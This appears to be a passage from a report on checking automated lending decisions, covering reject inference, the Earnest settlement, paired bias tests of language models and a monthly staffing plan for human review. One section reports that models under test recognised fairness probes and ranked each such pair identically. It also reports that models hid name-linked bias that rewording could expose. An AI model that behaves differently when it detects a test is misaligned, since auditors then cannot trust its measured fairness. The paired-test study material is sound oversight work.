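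An automated lender's scoring system should give two applicants with identical inputs the same score, so comparing their scores would reveal nothing. The FDIC's procedure concentrates on overrides, where staff departed from the score. The example lender should examine overrides and also what happened before scoring, such as whether staff helped one applicant replace an unreadable payslip but refused another for an incomplete application.

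### Missing outcomes

An approved borrower may not miss a payment until a year after the decision. Refused applicants, who number 40,625 a month at the approval rates above, never receive the loan, so the lender does not find out whether they would have repaid it. Sargeant and colleagues point out that a person who takes over an uncertain case from the software has no better access to the future outcome.

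The lender's records therefore show when it approved someone who couldn't repay, but not when it refused someone who would have. A scoring model that becomes too strict can even seem to improve, because fewer of the borrowers it approves default. If the lender then retrains the model only on approved applicants, the training data will contain no evidence that the old model was wrong about the people it refused.

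A lender can partly remedy this by buying credit bureau data to see whether refused applicants repaid similar loans from other lenders. The data leave out everyone who could not borrow elsewhere, and those who did borrow may have paid higher interest, which makes default more likely. The lender can also use reject inference, a family of statistical methods that estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. Simple versions assume that they would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded characteristics. These versions require little computation, but the assumption fails if the two groups differ in ways that the records don't capture.

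The most direct remedy is to approve a few randomly chosen applicants from just below the cut-off. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $400 and an unpaid one costs it $3,000, so the lender breaks even when 11.8% of loans go unpaid. Each month it approves 200 of these applicants, for whom the score predicts a 15% default rate. If the score is right, the lender loses about $110 a loan, or $22,000 a month. If only 9% default, it earns about $94 a loan and has been turning away profitable customers.

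One month's loans would not settle the question. If 18 of the 200 borrowers defaulted, the 95% range for the default rate would be 5.8% to 13.8%, which includes the break-even point. Six months of such loans would narrow the range to between 7.5% and 10.8%, but could cost $132,000 if the score turned out to be right. Borrowers who default also damage their credit records. The experiment covers only people near the cut-off, so it would not detect an applicant whose score is far too low because a credit bureau mixed up two people.

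The lender can learn something from existing loans without that cost. If approved borrowers from the smaller group default less often than others with the same score, the score probably overstates their risk, and some of the applicants the lender refused from that group might have repaid.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, Massachusetts settled a case against a student loan company that involved both kinds of failure. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025) said in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* that Earnest Operations would pay the state $2.5 million and change how it tests and governs its models. In the full agreement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest denies the allegations and admits nothing. The parties settled without litigation, so no court tested the evidence.

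Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model scored applicants partly on the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate of loan defaults associated with their college. The office alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Someone reading a single file could not have seen such a pattern, only an ordinary financial statistic. The office also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact.

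The refusal notices allegedly contained errors that someone reading the files could have caught. When employees refused applicants by hand, they chose reasons from a menu that sometimes left out factors the models used, such as the college default rate. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one, and an employee then had to work out why the scoring model had refused the applicant. Adding a person at this point did not help, because the employee had no insight into how the scoring model had reached its result.

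People had also made the decisions themselves inconsistent. According to the office, underwriters could override the models on approvals and prices until 2018 and had no written policy for exceptions. Some applicants in similar financial circumstances received different results. Earnest then allegedly designed a model for another loan product to replicate, at least in part, its earlier decisions, which would have built the inconsistencies of human judgement into an automated system.

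Another allegation was that, until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card. Anyone who read the list of automatic rules could have found and questioned this one without files or statistics, so the example lender should have someone review its rules as well as its outputs.

The agreement requires Earnest to test its underwriting models for fair lending problems every year and after trigger events, such as a model update or a credible employee complaint. Earnest must also monitor human underwriters' decisions every year and have methods for validating each reason on every refusal notice. A monthly sample could not meet that last requirement, but software that compares every letter with its scoring record could help.

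### Tests of language models in credit decisions

Lenders can also look for unequal treatment by changing one detail in a file, such as the applicant's name, and running it through the system again. This paired test can isolate the effect of that detail. Live records can't, because real applicants do not apply twice under different names. Researchers have recently used the test on language models, with mixed results.

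*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Each model received every application twice, once as recorded and once with the same applicant finances but details of a mostly white area of similar relative income in the same metropolitan region. Three of the models refused the original version more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the altered versions.

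The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused both versions about equally often but gave different reasons. In cases from Hispanic areas in New York where it refused both, it cited the vague category "Other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the altered versions. A lender that compared only approval rates would have missed this. Another model cited credit history more often in some minority areas, although the prompts contained no credit history. Someone reading one of those refusals could see that the reason had no basis, but only the paired results showed that the model gave it more often in some areas.

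Instructions to be fair were unreliable. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. The models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would in practice, because the prompts left out credit scores and savings. Agarwal and colleagues also did not use each model's usual prompt format or test the large commercial models that a lender would be more likely to choose.

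Larger, more recent models did better in a test based on names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, invented cases in lending, hiring and medical triage that differed only in names suggesting the person's race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically clear difference after correction for the number of tests. But the researchers used only 12 lending profiles, and the test in which models ranked loan applicants against each other was not sensitive enough to rule out a gap as large as one reported in earlier research on charitable aid.

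These findings are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues, who used different models and stated the share of minority residents in the prompt. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports that several open models recommended worse outcomes for minority applicants when researchers stated an applicant's race outright. Each result applies to particular models and a particular clue about race, so a lender needs to test its own system with the information that system receives.

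The design of the test also affects the result. When files differed only in one small detail, the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study usually described the request as a test of fairness or bias. They also gave every such file the same rank, whether the detail was race or a hobby. The lender should therefore mix its pairs among ordinary applications. It can also plant an artificial disparity, as the researchers did, to check that the test would detect a real one.

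Equal results may not last. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 approved mortgage applicants with typically Black names and typically white names equally often, but its internal calculations still contained a strong signal associated with the names. When the researchers amplified that signal and fed it back into the model's middle layers, they reversed almost all decisions of some kinds. This intervention was artificial, but they also produced biased decisions by rewording the prompts and by retraining a very small part of the model. A lender that changes its prompt or retrains its model should therefore repeat the paired test.

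The example lender does not use a language model to decide who gets a loan. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models typically perform worse than established methods on the tables of figures used in credit scoring. But the lender's letter-writing model could still give some groups vaguer explanations, which a paired test could detect.

### A monthly plan for the lender

The plan below uses the judge, sample size and failure rate from the earlier examples. It assumes that 2% of refused applicants appeal and that the chatbot has 20,000 conversations a month.

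| Failure | Check | Human role | Monthly volume | Finding that triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or missing reason in a letter | Code comparison and LLM judge | Read every letter the judge flags | 100,000 by software, 5,850 by people | One confirmed critical fault |
| Faults that the judge misses | Random sample | Compare letters with scoring records before seeing the judge's verdict | 1,522 letters, plus 20 with planted faults | 24 faulty letters, or five that the judge passed |
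| Wrong data about an applicant | Record checks | Compare the data with payslips and credit reports | 100,000 by software, 300 of the sampled files by people | One error that changed a decision |
| Misleading chatbot answer | LLM judge | Read 500 flagged and 300 random conversations | 20,000 by software, 800 by people | One false statement about approval or an applicant's rights |
| Gap between groups | Approval rates, adjusted for accepted credit factors | Investigate the cause and compare similar files | 100,000 by software, up to 450 files by people after a trigger | An adjusted gap above one point for two months |
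| Weakening score | Predicted and actual defaults, plus the population stability index | Decide whether to adjust or rebuild the model | All open loans and new applications | Defaults outside the expected range for two months |
| Wrongful refusal | Appeals, and random approvals below the cut-off | Reconsider each appeal | About 810 appeals and 200 loans | A repeated cause among overturned refusals, or defaults clearly below break-even |
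| Unequal treatment after a change | Paired test | Design the pairs and read outputs that differ | 1,000 pairs before each new model or prompt | Differences that consistently disadvantage one group |

A single critical fault triggers the correction and search described earlier. The other triggers have to allow for chance. Reviewers will find 24 or more faulty letters in the sample in only about 2% of months if the failure rate stays at 1%, but in about 90% of months if it doubles. The second trigger in that row monitors the judge. Five or more missed faults in the sample would be unusual at the judge's current sensitivity of 90%, but would occur about 88% of the time if its sensitivity fell to 50%.

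If reviewers miss many of the planted faults, the lender should lower its triggers. It should also make a named manager responsible for each trigger, with the power to stop automatic sending or suspend a model.

The regular human work takes about 1,190 hours a month, or eight full-time people, assuming five minutes for each letter or conversation, 20 minutes for each set of documents and half an hour for each appeal. Comparing 450 similar files at half an hour each would add about 225 hours.

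#### The case for more human review

Under this plan, most refused applicants never deal with a person. HIIG describes how German banks often involve people earlier, through a traffic-light system. Green leads to approval, red to refusal, and yellow to a risk analyst who makes the final decision. The example lender could likewise have loan officers review 2,000 applications it plans to refuse from people with unusual income, such as parental leave, before the letters go out. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 1,000 hours and require nearly seven more people.

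Based on the lending experiments described earlier, sending uncertain cases to officers is more likely to help if they speak to applicants than if they only reread the same file. Sargeant and colleagues warn that it can also disadvantage applicants from groups with thin credit records, who would wait longer and whose results would depend more on which officer they got. The lender would have to compare waiting times and results between groups.

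The lender may also want people to read extra letters, including some that look ordinary, in the first weeks after it introduces a new loan product or letter-writing model.

#### The case for less

Human review of flagged letters is the strongest candidate for cuts, since about 85% of those letters are sound. Switching to an automated judge with 99% specificity would save about 330 hours of reading a month. More human discretion can also make decisions less consistent, as the allegations against Earnest illustrate. Counting all the decisions would measure a gap between groups better than any practical amount of letter reading.

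If the lender needs to save staff time, it should reduce false alarms before it shrinks the random sample. Accepting a margin of 0.75 percentage points instead of 0.5 would cut the sample to about 680 letters, but only about seven of those would be faulty, and the lender would notice much later if its judge began to miss more faulty letters. It could use some of the hours saved by reducing false alarms to check original documents and hear appeals, where people can find evidence that the software never had.
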